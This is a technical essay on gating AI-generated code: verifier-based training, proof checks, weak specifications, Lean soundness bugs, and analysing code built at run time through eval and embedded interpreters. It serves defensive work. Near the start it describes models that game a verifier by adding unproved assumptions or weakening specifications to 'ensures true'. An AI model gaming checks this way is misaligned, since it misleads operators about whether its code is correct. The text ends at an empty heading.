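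Training on a verifier's feedback also helps. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that scores rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny programs, and from 56.3 to 100 per cent on the SWE-Proof benchmark. The training included an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier.

Such an audit is necessary because a model can satisfy a verifier without proving anything useful. Bursuc and colleagues' system looked for commands that make the checker assume a result without proof, and for specifications that a model had changed to `ensures true`, a condition that always holds. Serbanuta and colleagues required the theorem to match the original byte for byte and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. A gate that accepts proofs from a model needs to check both for unproved assumptions and for changes to the specification.

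Most of the benchmark programs are short, though some examples are larger, such as the distributed key-value stores that *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) generated with proofs in hours instead of months. But Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how well their results will apply to their customers' code, for which someone must write the specifications from scratch.

### Stating the right property

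In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, expects more of the work to go into defining what "correct" means. Evidence from short programs supports this. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 files in which models had written the specification. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3 per cent passed three further checks on the specification's meaning.

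One of the programs was supposed to return the shortest list from a collection. Its specification required the result to have the right length but omitted the requirement that it come from the collection. Given the lists `[1, 2]` and `[3]`, a program could return `[9]` and still satisfy the specification.

Testing specifications on sample inputs and outputs caught some of these errors, rejecting 23.6 per cent of the accepted files. But Verus could prove only 63.2 per cent of the remaining specifications equivalent to the reference versions. Some of the others may also be correct, since a failed proof attempt doesn't establish a difference. Wang and colleagues also selected 61 of the 762 reference specifications for review and found likely defects in 36, which is almost 5 per cent of the whole set even if all the others are correct.

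A specification can also be missing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier pipeline in which Claude Opus 4.7 writes Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the samples on a common set of programming tasks, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted samples had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what must be true of the result. Dafny had shown little more than that these samples were well formed and would terminate. This followed from the pipeline's design, since its example prompt had no postcondition either.

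Vempaty's team then tested their own pipeline, which requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11 to 15 per cent of the verified samples failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, although faulty tests or translations could also produce these failures. In the team's example of a weak specification, a program meant to find the largest number in a list only has to return a non-negative answer, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

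An operator can test a specification before relying on it. *P³* (2026) checks that a known implementation satisfies the specification and that deliberately altered versions of that implementation fail it. A language model then looks for specifications that are trivial or irrelevant. Program A should pass a specification of the sales policy, and program B should fail it.

Specifications are easier to write for a safety gate than for proofs of correctness. "Writes no files" is the same property for every program, so people can write it once and review it carefully. "Returns the total of the `amount` column" applies to only one task, so a pipeline that had to prove it would usually have to let a model write the specification. For short programs, stating what the program should compute is now harder than finding the proof. A gate that only enforces a fixed policy mostly avoids this difficulty,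 but the policy still has to cover every way of writing a file.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the stated property. Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software, proved that a parser written in Rust always returns normally, fails in a controlled way, or runs forever. This rules out memory corruption but allows an infinite loop. Dafny can prove that a program finishes, but such a proof doesn't limit how long the program takes. The sales policy's limits of 2 seconds and 256 MB must therefore be enforced at run time.

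Code outside the proof can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for anything under a gigabyte. An AI agent ran the library 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

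It did find two other bugs. The first was in the part of the library that reads archive files, which had no proofs. That part crashed on a 156-byte file that was marked as containing several exabytes. The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store an array, the runtime reserved 24 bytes more than the requested size. When the requested size was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read a vast amount of data into them.

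The operator also has to separately verify or carefully review each host function a program calls, because the proof relies on assumptions about what these functions do. Suppose the proof for a sales program assumes that `read_sales()` opens only `sales.csv`. If the function follows a link to another file, the proof is still valid but the program breaks the policy.

Verification can also depend on the assumption that the compiler is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a mismatch between Lean's definition of a text operation and the compiled version. For one extreme input, the definition returned an empty string and the compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results produced a contradiction, which let Lean prove anything. The exploit requires `native_decide`, a command that accepts the compiled code's answer as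 part of a proof, and Lean lists its use as an extra axiom. Serbanuta and colleagues' check forbids this command. Avoiding it protects the proof, but a verified program still depends on the compiler when it runs.

Even the kernel can accept a false proof. In July 2026, Lean fixed a bug that let a malicious file get any theorem accepted, even by the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs (Lean, 2026). An independent checker called nanoda didn't have that bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and a different bug in nanoda. Lean also describes a later case in which both checkers accepted the same false proof.

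These bugs are unlikely to affect a proof written in good faith, but an attacker could look for more. An operator who accepts proofs from untrusted sources should run at least two up-to-date checkers. Lean files, like programs with macros, can run their own code while Lean processes them, so this step also needs a sandbox.

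## Analysing code that a program builds from data

Allowlists, scanners and verifiers examine code that exists before the program runs, but program C gets part of its code from `sales.csv` while running. Its syntax tree contains the call to `eval` but not the strings that `eval` will run.

A pipeline could first parse every cell and confirm that each one holds a number, but the result would apply only to that version of the file. Someone may edit the file before the program runs, or use the same program next month on new sales. To approve program C for every file, the checker has to allow for every string a cell could hold, including every Python expression.

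### What a sound analysis must assume

Just before the first call to `eval`, an analyser has precise information about program C, which has imported `csv` and opened one file for reading. After the call, almost none of that information is reliable. Python's `eval` accepts only expressions, so a cell can't contain a statement such as `import csv`, but an expression can call any function it can access, including some that run statements. A sound analysis must therefore assume that the cell may have written a file, opened a network connection or replaced one of the program's own functions, and that `eval` may have returned something other than a number.

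The loss affects the rest of the program too. Goel, Donat-Bouillud and colleagues point out in *What We Eval in the Shadows* (2021) that programs in R, a language for statistics, can redefine their operators, so after one `eval` an analyser must allow for the possibility that `+` now opens a network connection. Adding two numbers in Python is safer, but a cell could still replace `open` or `total`, so the analyser can't be sure what later calls to them will do.

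More generally, let *S* be the set of strings that could reach `eval`. A sound analyser has to combine the effects of every program in *S*. For program C, *S* contains every string, so the combined effects include every possible policy violation. The analyser therefore rejects program C, even if the actual file contains only numbers.

Goel and colleagues quote a 2015 argument that a practical analysis may give up soundness by treating `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the string in advance. They consider this too optimistic. This assumption may be tolerable in a tool that helps programmers find bugs, but a gate that relied on it would pass program C.

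### Other ways to run data as code

`eval` is only the best-known form of runtime evaluation:

| Form | Example | What the data determines |
|---|---|---|
| Function constructor | JavaScript's `Function("x", body)` | the body of a new function |
| Dynamic import | `importlib.import_module(name)` | which module's top-level code runs |
| Lookup by name | `getattr(obj, name)()` | which method the program calls |
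| Unsafe deserialisation | `pickle.loads(data)` | which functions run while Python rebuilds saved objects |
| Downloaded code | `exec(requests.get(url).text)` | the whole of the new code |
| Shell command | `os.system(command)` | what the shell runs |

Program D belongs in the last row because it builds a shell command from a cell. These forms differ in how wide a range of code they could run. A dynamic import can load only modules that Python can find on the machine, so an operator can limit the choice by installing few modules. Downloaded code can be anything, and it can change between downloads.

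A rule that looks for the word `eval` misses most of the ways a program can build code from data. *The Eval that Men Do* (Richards, Hammer and colleagues) identifies eight ways for a web page to create JavaScript while it runs, such as passing text to a timer or writing a new script tag into the page. Direct calls to `eval` were a clear minority of the recorded uses. Lookup by name is also easy to disguise. *SEA* (Arceri, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2017) describes Android ransomware that stores the method name `open` in a scrambled string and reconstructs it just before using the camera.

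The unsafe programs in STELP's test included several of these forms. Shinde and colleagues list 41 samples of code injection, such as calling `eval` on a user's input, 39 that let outside input choose a class or module, and 45 that brought in functions from an untrusted source, for example by downloading code and running it.

### How often programs use eval

In March 2011, Richards and colleagues recorded 550,358 calls to `eval` with a modified web browser. They used the 100 most popular websites by hand for one to five minutes each, and automatically loaded the 10,000 most popular for 30 seconds each, both with and without random clicks. They report that 82 per cent of the top 100 used `eval`, as did about half of the larger group. The figure for the larger group is less certain, because a later breakdown in the same paper, which separates `eval` from the other mechanisms, gives only 23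 to 31 per cent.

Most of these calls did something simple, such as reading a field of an object or loading JSON data, which is also valid JavaScript. On the sites that the researchers used by hand, 76 per cent of the strings fell into categories that ordinary code could usually replace. About half of the strings came entirely from text and simple values within the program. Across all the samples, 98.6 per cent of the places that called `eval` always received the same kind of string.

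Richards and colleagues had hoped to show that other features could replace `eval`, but they concluded that their data didn't support this. Between 18 and 33 per cent of the strings passed to `eval`, depending on the sample, fitted none of their categories, and those strings did many different things.

The R study is much larger. Goel and colleagues recorded 49,296,059 calls while running 240,327 scripts from 15,401 R packages, and found that 22 per cent of the packages used `eval`. R programmers often use it where other languages provide macros. End users' own scripts used `eval` far less. A collection of 7,931 scripts from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, had only 74 calls to `eval` in 665,000 lines of code.

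Both studies predate the widespread use of generated programs. JavaScript now has a standard function for reading JSON, which removes one of the main reasons programs used `eval` in 2011. A short generated script for analysing data probably resembles a Kaggle script more than an R package, so it may rarely contain `eval` itself. But it may still call a library function that evaluates its argument as code, which an allowlist should treat like `eval`.

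Studies of model-written code only hint at how often it calls functions such as `eval`, which run code built from data. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched code from ChatGPT conversations for four kinds of weakness, including unsafe deserialisation but not `eval`. Semgrep's alerts in Lunghi and colleagues' tests show that models do write `eval` calls, but not how often they would on ordinary tasks. An operator can get a more useful figure by counting such calls in the syntax trees of programs the pipeline has already received.

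A low rate wouldn't make `eval` safe to permit, because attackers also use it. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which 53 per cent of the malicious JavaScript samples used `eval` to hide or carry out an attack.

### Forbidding it

Kashyap and colleagues list four ways for static analysis to handle `eval`: forbid it, rewrite programs to remove it, make assumptions about its behaviour and enforce them at run time, or update the analysis when new code arrives. Their own analyser, JSAI, forbids `eval` and warns if a program might call it. None of the 28 programs in their benchmark did. They consider the ban reasonable for browser add-ons, whose reviewers strongly discourage `eval`, and for compiler-generated JavaScript.

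Forbidding `eval` also suits generated programs, because there is usually no old code to preserve and the model can write another version. However, the new version may not work, since removing `eval` often means restructuring the code around it.

The ban must also cover every form in the table above, and any use of a forbidden name, not just calls to it. A ban is not an option when the program's purpose is to run supplied code, as with a notebook or a tool that runs other programs' tests.

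### Replacing predictable uses

Programmers sometimes use `eval` only because they don't know a simpler way. This code looks up a tax rate by region:

```python
rate_north = 0.20
rate_south = 0.15
rate = eval("rate_" + region)
```

A dictionary does the same job:

```python
rates = {"north": 0.20, "south": 0.15}
rate = rates[region]
```

The dictionary version is safe even if `region` comes from an untrusted file. Python uses the text only as a lookup key, and an unknown region causes an error. The two versions behave the same only for the expected regions, because the original would also run other text as code. Whoever makes the replacement has to decide that nobody needs that behaviour.

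Jensen and colleagues automated some of these replacements in 2012 by extending TAJS, the JavaScript analyser. As Arceri and colleagues describe it, TAJS replaces a call to `eval` when it can show that the argument is always the same string. If the string is always `x = x + 1;`, TAJS replaces the call with that statement. If the argument could be either of two strings, TAJS stops with an error.

*Eval begone!*, also from 2012, presents Evalorizer, a tool that helps programmers remove unneeded `eval` calls. It builds on the finding that most strings passed to `eval` follow a few predictable patterns, and its success rate on logs from the top 100 websites was over 97 per cent. But a log contains only past strings, and an attacker can supply a new one that fits none of the patterns. A gate therefore has to check and run the rewritten program, rather than approve the original because its past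 strings looked harmless.

### Estimating the possible strings

An analyser can sometimes keep `eval` in the program and still get a useful result by working out a small enough *S*. Mastroeni and Arceri (2021), in *Improving Dynamic Code Analysis by Code Abstraction*, use the example of a variable that holds either `a:=0` or `a:=1`, where `:=` assigns a value. A program could produce it like this:

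```
if x > 0:   s := "a:=0"
else:       s := "a:=1"
eval(s)
```

What the analyser can conclude depends on how it describes `s`:

| Description of `s` | Strings it includes | Conclusion about `eval(s)` |
|---|---|---|
| One known string, or else unknown | every string | it could do anything |
| The shared beginning | `a:=` followed by anything | it could do anything, since more statements may follow |
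| A set of up to two strings | `a:=0` and `a:=1` | it sets `a` to 0 or 1 and does nothing else |

With the last description, the analyser parses both strings and treats the call as a choice between two assignments. It can then prove that the call writes no file. If the program later divides by `a`, the analyser will correctly warn that `a` may be 0.

A set with a size limit isn't enough when a loop builds the string. Here is another of Mastroeni and Arceri's examples, slightly simplified:

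```
s := "x=5"
while i < 3:
    s := s + "5"
    i := i + 1
s := s + ";"
eval(s)
```

If the starting value of `i` is unknown, `s` could be `x=5;`, `x=55;`, `x=555;` and so on without limit. The analyser can't list all of these, but a short grammar describes them:

```
program  →  "x=" fives ";"
fives    →  "5"  or  "5" fives
```

The second rule refers to itself, which allows any number of fives. In practice, the analyser stores a grammar this simple as a *finite automaton*, a diagram with a fixed number of states. Reading another 5 leads back to the same state. The analyser finds the automaton by abstract interpretation, much as it finds a range for a counter. After several passes through the loop, it merges states that accept the same continuations up to a chosen length. A greater length gives a more precise estimate but takes more computation.

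The analyser then has to turn the automaton back into code that it can analyse. SEA, the analyser by Arceri and colleagues, does this in steps:

1. It splits the automaton's text into statements at semicolons and braces.
2. It discards pieces that can't be valid code.
3. It writes a replacement program, with random choices where the automaton branches and loops where it repeats.
4. It analyses the replacement program in the same way as the original.

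In one test, the string contained `x:=x+1;` exactly twice. SEA's estimate allowed one or more repetitions, so the replacement program had a loop that might never end. SEA could still show that the new code only increases `x`, but not that it finishes. TAJS stopped with an error on this program and on one with two possible strings.

SEA's method works when the repeated part is a whole statement. In the `x=5` example, the repetition falls inside a number, so each string is a different statement and no finite program can contain them all. Mastroeni and Arceri replace these statements with a single abstract assignment, "`x` becomes some number written with fives", then simplify it to a form the analyser can represent. For example, if the analyser tracks only whether numbers are positive, negative or zero, the assignment becomes "`x` becomes some positive number". They had implemented the conversion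 by 2021, but their analyser couldn't yet process the result.

### Where the estimate stops working

These methods are far from ready to check Python code before it runs. SEA analyses a toy language with no functions or objects, and its designers tested it on just over 100 small programs that they wrote or chose themselves. Analysing the replacement programs also took longer than estimating the strings.

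Generated code can call `eval` on more generated code, which can do the same. SEA follows these nested calls only to a fixed depth, beyond which its results may be unsound. Arceri and colleagues suggest assuming, at that limit, that every variable named in the string could have any value. A gate could instead simply refuse the program.

Unrestricted input is a more basic obstacle. SEA represents an unknown input as "any string", so it can continue where TAJS would stop, but its estimate then includes every program in the language. Fixed text around the input doesn't narrow the estimate much, because if a program evaluates `"a:=" + text`, the unknown text can complete the assignment and then start another statement. Program C has no fixed text, so *S* is as large as it can be.

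The estimate becomes useful again if the program restricts the text it evaluates. Suppose program C passed a cell to `eval` only if it consisted of digits, `+` and `*`. An analyser could then show that no cell can name a function, which rules out writing files and using the network. It still couldn't show that the program stays within its time and memory limits, because `**` means "to the power of" in Python, and a seven-character cell such as `9**9**9` can produce a number with about 370 million digits.

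### Rewriting program C

Program C needs `eval` only for cells such as `3*4`. A small arithmetic parser can handle those:

```python
import csv

def value(text):
    amount = 0.0
    for term in text.split("+"):
        product = 1.0
        for factor in term.split("*"):
            product = product * float(factor)
        amount = amount + product
    return amount

def total(path):
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
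        return sum(value(row["amount"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f))

result = total("sales.csv")
```

For a cell containing `3*4+2`, `value` splits the text at the plus sign into `3*4` and `2`. It then splits `3*4` into 3 and 4, multiplies them, and adds 2 to get 14. If any piece isn't a number, `float` raises an error and the program stops. A power such as `2**3` also fails, because splitting it leaves an empty piece between the asterisks.

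This rewrite restores the guarantees that `eval` removed, because every operation that can run now appears in the program's text. The cells determine which numbers the program adds and multiplies, but they can't introduce a call to another function. The checker can therefore compare all the operations with the allowlist, which needs a few new entries for `for` loops, addition, multiplication and the `split` method. A taint analyser can follow each cell as far as `float`, which returns a number or fails. Neither result depends on the file's contents, so both still apply if someone edits the file after the check.

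The new version also limits resource use better than a character filter in front of `eval`. Each loop goes through a finite list, so `value` always finishes, and Python stores each of these numbers in a fixed amount of space, however large it becomes. The new version still needs run-time limits because, as with program A, a very long file could take more than two seconds.

The rewrite causes an error on some cells that worked in program C, such as `10-3` and `(2+3)*4`. Supporting subtraction, division and brackets requires a longer parser, which should limit how deeply brackets can nest. The operator could write this parser once and supply it to every program as a permitted function, which would add it to the trusted base. Python's standard `ast.literal_eval` is a good replacement for `eval` when the text contains only plain values, such as numbers and lists, but it rejects `3*4`.

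A parser like this is an interpreter for a very small language, and it is safe because of what that language leaves out. If a later version let cells call functions by name, the checker would again have to work out which functions a cell could reach.

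## Which checks still hold when data is run as code

Runtime evaluation adds code after checks on a program's text have finished, so those checks don't cover it. Checks on the program's effects, such as the files it opens and the servers it contacts, still hold because they apply to whatever code causes those effects. The added code, for example, still has to open a file before it can write to one.

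Suppose a cell in `sales.csv` contains an expression that writes to a log, and program C evaluates that expression. An allowlist that permitted `eval` would have passed the program before it read the cell. A monitor that intercepts every request to open a file would stop the write, whether the request came from the program's own text, a library or the cell.

Evaluated code must not be able to bypass or change the monitor that checks it. A guarded `open` function inside ordinary Python doesn't meet this requirement, because a cell can reach the original `open` through attributes. A monitor also can't prevent harm that has no forbidden effect. For example, a cell can make `total` return the wrong number without making a file or network request that would reveal the change.

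### Programs that contain their own interpreter

A program can follow instructions in data without using `eval`. Program E reads a list of steps from a file:

```python
actions = {"show": print, "save": save}

for line in open("steps.txt"):
    name, argument = line.split(maxsplit=1)
    actions[name](argument)
```

Here `save` is a function, defined elsewhere in the program, that adds its argument to `notes.txt`. The loop is a small interpreter, and `steps.txt` is a program in its two-word language. A ban on `eval` has no effect on program E. A ban on interpreters wouldn't work either, because there is no clear line between reading settings from a file and following instructions in it.

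However, the file can only trigger operations that program E provides. A static analyser can conclude that, whatever `steps.txt` contains, the program may call `print` and `save` in any order, any number of times, with any text. It may therefore write to `notes.txt` but not to any other file, and it can't use the network. Under a policy that forbids writing, the checker has to refuse program E even if the current file doesn't contain `save`. Without `save` in the dictionary, the program would comply with the policy for every possible file.

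If the small language also had variables and loops, a file could describe almost any calculation, and no checker could always predict whether it would finish. The limit on the file's effects would still apply. The power of each operation matters much more than these additions. If `save` also took the filename from the data, one entry in the dictionary would give the file's author access to the whole disk.

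In *Infinite Footguns*, Zechner (2025) describes building a browser extension in which a model writes JavaScript to read and operate web pages. Many large sites have a security policy that forbids `eval`, which blocked the model's code, so Zechner put a JavaScript parser and interpreter, called JailJS, inside the extension. The browser runs the interpreter as ordinary extension code, and the site's ban doesn't apply because the interpreter processes the model's program as data.

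The objects that the extension supplies then determine what the model's program can do. By default, JailJS offers basic features such as arithmetic and text handling, but no network access. Zechner could supply the browser's `document` object to let the model click buttons, but that object gives access to the page's window, and through it to stored login details. He considers it futile to hide the dangerous properties one at a time. The extension could instead supply a few narrow functions, such as one that returns the page's text. The model's instructions would then have to explain these functions, whereas its training already covered the browser's standard ones.

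Zechner admits he can't completely rule out an escape from JailJS. It passes real JavaScript objects to the interpreted code, and some of their properties lead back to the surrounding page. The researchers who broke smolagents' Python interpreter exploited the same weakness. An embedded interpreter confines a program only if the program can't access the interpreter's own objects.

### Residual checks

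A *residual check* is a check that an analyser works out in advance and applies to code that arrives later. Chugh, Meister and colleagues developed the idea in *Staged Information Flow for JavaScript* (2009) for web pages that load advertisements and libraries from other companies. The analyser can study the page's own code thoroughly in advance, but an advertisement arrives only when someone opens the page, and a long analysis would keep them waiting.

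Here is a small page of this kind:

```javascript
let backup = document.cookie;
let home = "/start";
let colour = "blue";
runAdvert();                  // this code arrives later
document.location = home;
```

The cookie may contain the token that keeps the user logged in, and assigning to `document.location` sends the browser to another page. Suppose the policy is that the advertisement must not read the cookie or choose the next page. The analyser follows the cookie forwards and finds that `backup` holds a copy. It then works backwards from `document.location` and finds that its value comes from `home`. The residual check for the advertisement is therefore:

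- it must not read `document.cookie` or `backup`;
- it must not write to `document.location` or `home`.

The check accepts an advertisement that changes `colour` but rejects one that assigns a new address to `home`, even though that advertisement never mentions `document.location`. A list of forbidden browser features would have missed the second advertisement, because the danger lies in how the page later uses `home`.

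When the advertisement arrives, the browser only has to search its syntax tree for the listed names. Chugh and colleagues tested a prototype on a range of large websites and found that residual checks were orders of magnitude faster than checking all the code. In another summary of the work, they report almost no run-time overhead. These results make the method practical for code that has to start at once. But a crude check can be fast and still refuse many harmless scripts, so speed alone doesn't show how useful the checks are.

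A check on names works only if the new code can't reach a variable without naming it. JavaScript code can look up a field using a name made by joining two strings, so the check must refuse such lookups or assume they could reach any field. If the advertisement loads more code, the framework runs again on whatever is still unknown, so the later code must also pass a check.

The same approach works for program C. Its own code passes the result of each `eval` straight to `sum`, so a cell only ever needs to produce a number. The pipeline can supply this function under the name `eval`:

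```python
import ast

ALLOWED = (ast.Expression, ast.BinOp, ast.Add, ast.Mult, ast.Constant)

def checked_eval(text):
    tree = ast.parse(text, mode="eval")
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if not isinstance(node, ALLOWED):
            raise ValueError("not simple arithmetic")
        if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) not in (int, float):
            raise ValueError("not a number")
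    return eval(compile(tree, "cell", "eval"))
```

A cell containing `3*4` passes. A cell that calls a function fails, because the list includes neither calls nor names. The rule about constants matters because Python can multiply text, so a short cell could otherwise create a string of ten billion letters. The function runs the same tree that it checked, so the cell can't change between the check and the run.

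The main drawback, as with any run-time check, is that it may stop a program partway through. This is harmless in program C, which changes nothing outside itself, but a program that sends an invoice for each row could stop after sending most of them.

*Static, Staged and Dynamic Flow Analyses for JavaScript* (Jhala, 2010) compares this staged approach with one that does all the analysis at run time. The fully dynamic approach rewrites the JavaScript so that the program tracks its own data flows as it runs. It doesn't need the page's code in advance, but it loses the advance analysis that lets residual checks run with little computation.

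### Checking each string as it arrives

A pipeline can also send every evaluated string back through the parser, the allowlist and the scanners. This requires a *hook*, a point at which the interpreter passes the new code to the pipeline before running it.

*PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the design document for Python's audit hooks, lists events that Python reports to any hook the operator has installed. When a program calls `eval` on a string, Python raises a `compile` event that includes the string, and then an `exec` event with the compiled code. The hook can record the event, raise an error to prevent the operation, or end the process. For program C, the hook would receive each cell's text before the cell could run.

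An audit hook on Python's `compile` event catches many hidden calls that a search for the word `eval` would miss, because Python still has to compile the string however the program hides it or the call. Python also raises `compile` for ordinary imports from source files, so the hook has to allow the standard library's code. If the hook parses the string inside the same interpreter, it triggers another `compile` event, so it must avoid calling itself forever. Python raises separate events for imports and for the functions that pickle looks up while loading saved objects.

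Python's *sys* reference page describes these hooks as unsuitable for a sandbox and warns that malicious code can easily disable or bypass hooks added from Python. Python has no command for removing a hook, but code that can alter the interpreter's memory can disable one without it. To use a hook for security, the operator must at least install it from C before Python starts, and remove or closely watch modules such as `ctypes` that give access to memory. According to zooba and christianheimes (2019), in *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*, hooks written in C are faster and hard to bypass but require a custom build of Python. They recommend logging the events.

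People have tried to use the hooks as a sandbox anyway. After a hacking contest based a challenge on them, Python's security team received several reports of ways to bypass them. On Python's bug tracker, vstinner (2021) explained that audit events work as a denylist, so an attacker can use any operation for which the developers forgot to add an event. In the same discussion, christian.heimes (2021) noted that hooks may also fail to run in some conditions, such as late in the interpreter's shutdown.

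Removing runtime evaluation from Python altogether is difficult. Dower points out that Python needs to compile text to import modules from source, and that unless this ability is removed completely, a program has too many indirect ways to reach it. He adds that every past attempt to sandbox the standard interpreter has failed.

Windows has a similar hook for catching malicious scripts. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* describes how attackers evaded antivirus software that searched script files for known malicious text. They first split the text into pieces that the script would join later. When scanners began joining the pieces, attackers encoded them, and then scrambled them with small calculations that scanners couldn't practically imitate. But the script must eventually unscramble itself, because the script engine runs only plain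 code. AMSI lets the engine submit that plain code to a scanner just before running it.

Microsoft Office uses AMSI to check effects as well. While a macro runs, Office keeps a log of its recent calls. If the macro makes a call that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office pauses the macro, sends the log to the scanner, and then resumes or stops the macro based on the scan result.

AMSI gives the scanner better text to examine, but a scanner that looks for known malicious code can still miss new malicious code. A gate for generated programs should therefore compare the submitted text with an allowlist instead. Microsoft states that AMSI doesn't currently support Python. An operator could write software that submits Python strings to AMSI, but the standard interpreter won't do so by itself.

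Checking strings one at a time can also miss data flows between them, whichever hook supplies the strings. One string might store a customer's name in `x`, and a later one might pass `x` to a shell. A taint scanner would find the source in the first string and the sink in the second, but not the connection. To connect the two, it has to keep a record of the running program's variables or use a residual check that already takes the surrounding code into account.

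Repeating the whole pipeline is slow too. Siboni and colleagues' full audit took about 0.05 seconds per program. At that rate, checking 10,000 cells would take more than eight minutes, while the sales policy's limit is two seconds. A pipeline can save time by caching the strings it has approved, provided that nothing they depend on has changed.

Program E's steps don't trigger a hook on `compile`, because Python never compiles them. But Python does raise an event when `save` opens its file, so a hook on that event can stop the write.

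### Evaluating text with limited capabilities

A *capability* is a reference that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. An open file is an example, because only code that holds it can read the file. If evaluated text starts with a few chosen capabilities and can't obtain others, the operator doesn't need to predict what the text will contain.

Hardened JavaScript is a proposed mode of the language that works this way. The program that sets it up, called the host, first calls `lockdown`, which secures JavaScript's built-in objects. It then creates a *compartment*, which has its own global variables and its own versions of `eval` and the other evaluators:

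```javascript
lockdown();
const room = new Compartment({
  globals: harden({ readSales }),
  __options__: true
});
room.evaluate(text);
```

The text can call `readSales` and use ordinary features such as arrays and arithmetic. It can't contact a server, because the compartment doesn't contain `fetch`, the usual function for doing so. If the text calls `eval` on another string, that string runs in the same compartment, and so does anything it evaluates in turn. Nested evaluation therefore gives the program no extra access, although it makes static analysis much harder.

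Compartments share one set of built-in objects. If each had its own arrays, a test for whether a value is an array could fail on values from another compartment, and many existing libraries would break. But sharing would be dangerous if programs could change these objects. Suppose the host calls `results.push(total)` to add to a list of results. Every JavaScript array gets its `push` function from the same shared object. Evaluated text could replace that function with its own without using a file, a network connection or any other obvious power. The next time the host added a result, the replacement would run with access to the host's list.

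`lockdown` prevents this by freezing the shared objects, so the attempt to replace `push` fails. Freezing also stops two programs from communicating by writing to a shared object.

Code could also escape a compartment through a function. In ordinary JavaScript, every function links to `Function`, an evaluator that turns text into a new function. If the host passed one of its own functions into a compartment, code there could follow the link to the host's evaluator and run text outside the compartment. After `lockdown`, the shared link leads to a dummy that only raises an error.

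*SES*, the documentation for a library that adds this mode to existing JavaScript engines, says that a program in a new compartment can't change the shared objects, read or write anything outside it, or measure time, as long as the library and everything it depends on are correct. The program can still run forever and use unlimited memory. An endless loop in one compartment stops every other program in the same JavaScript environment, including the host, so the operator needs to run the code in a separate process that the system can stop from outside.

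Each capability the host adds can weaken these guarantees. `harden` freezes an object so that other programs can't replace its functions, but it doesn't limit what those functions do. If `readSales` accepted a filename, it would be as dangerous in a compartment as anywhere else. A random number generator can also leak information, because two programs that draw from the same one can detect each other's draws. Compartments therefore leave out `Math.random` and the clock unless the host supplies them.

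The mode has a fairly good record. The developers report that three engineers reviewed the library for four weeks in 2021 and found no previously unknown vulnerabilities, and that a later search led by MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, found no critical flaws. But Agoric's *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security* describes a series of bugs in an earlier evaluator that had a similar design and no longer receives security updates. The trusted base is also large, since it includes the JavaScript engine and any code that ran before `lockdown`.

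Python's `eval` doesn't offer the same protection. A program can give it a dictionary of the names that the text may use, leaving out `open` and every other built-in function. But the text can still escape this restriction through attributes, and the standard interpreter has no equivalent of `lockdown`. An interpreter such as Monty is a better basis for this method in Python.

Program C suits the method well because its cells need no capabilities. *SES* describes programs in an empty compartment as useful only as "glorified calculators", but a cell containing `3*4` only needs to calculate.

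### Validating machine code created at run time

Many language engines translate frequently used parts of a program into machine code while the program runs. This *just-in-time compilation* makes JavaScript much faster, but it creates new machine code after any initial check. *Language-Independent Sandboxing of Just-In-Time Compilation and Self-Modifying Code* (Ansel, Marchenko and colleagues, 2011) extends Google's Native Client to handle this by applying the original validator to every new piece of code.

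The compiler runs as untrusted code and can't write to executable memory. When it has produced a new function, it asks a small trusted runtime to install it, and the runtime does the following:

1. It checks that the requested location is in the right area and properly aligned.
2. It copies the code into private memory, so that another thread can't change it after the check.
3. It runs the standard validator on the copy.
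4. It checks that the destination is free and reserves it.
5. It copies the code there, keeping a halt instruction at the start of each 32-byte block until the rest is in place.

Native Client's runtime doesn't have to recheck old code when new code arrives. Its rules apply to each piece of code separately, and a jump from one piece to another may land only at the start of a block. If all the code in memory follows the rules and each change preserves them, the code will continue to follow them. This doesn't hold for evaluated Python, where a single line can replace `total` and change the meaning of code that has already passed the check.

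Engines also edit code they have already installed. Google's V8 JavaScript engine stores information about objects inside its machine code and updates it as the program runs. When Ansel and colleagues turned this feature off, V8 ran about 12 times slower, so a sandbox that forbade editing would have been of little use. Their sandbox allows an edit only if the new instructions have the same boundaries as the old ones and leave the safety guards unchanged. For instance, the engine can replace an address inside an instruction but can't merge two short instructions into a long one. Before reusing memory for entirely different code, the runtime must confirm that no thread is still partway through the old code.

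The runtime validates code only when the engine creates or changes it, so a function that runs a million times needs only one check. Most of the slowdown comes from the guards and padding that the rules require. These are the average slowdowns for V8 and for Mono, an engine that runs C#:

| Engine and benchmark | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| V8, its own benchmark suite | 28% | 51% |
| V8, SunSpider | 32% | 60% |
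| Mono, SciMark | 2% | 21% |

The 64-bit versions are slower because they need extra instructions to guard memory access, whereas the processor does this in the 32-bit versions. The slowdowns are moderate for 2011 hardware. Adapting each engine required changing less than 3 per cent of its code.

In return, the compiler no longer has to be trusted to confine the code. A bug in V8 might still produce a wrong answer, but the validator would refuse any machine code that could leave the sandbox. The guarantee covers only memory, instructions and jumps. What the code may do inside the sandbox depends on the policy. If the operator gives the engine access to every file, valid machine code can delete them all.

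### What each stage loses

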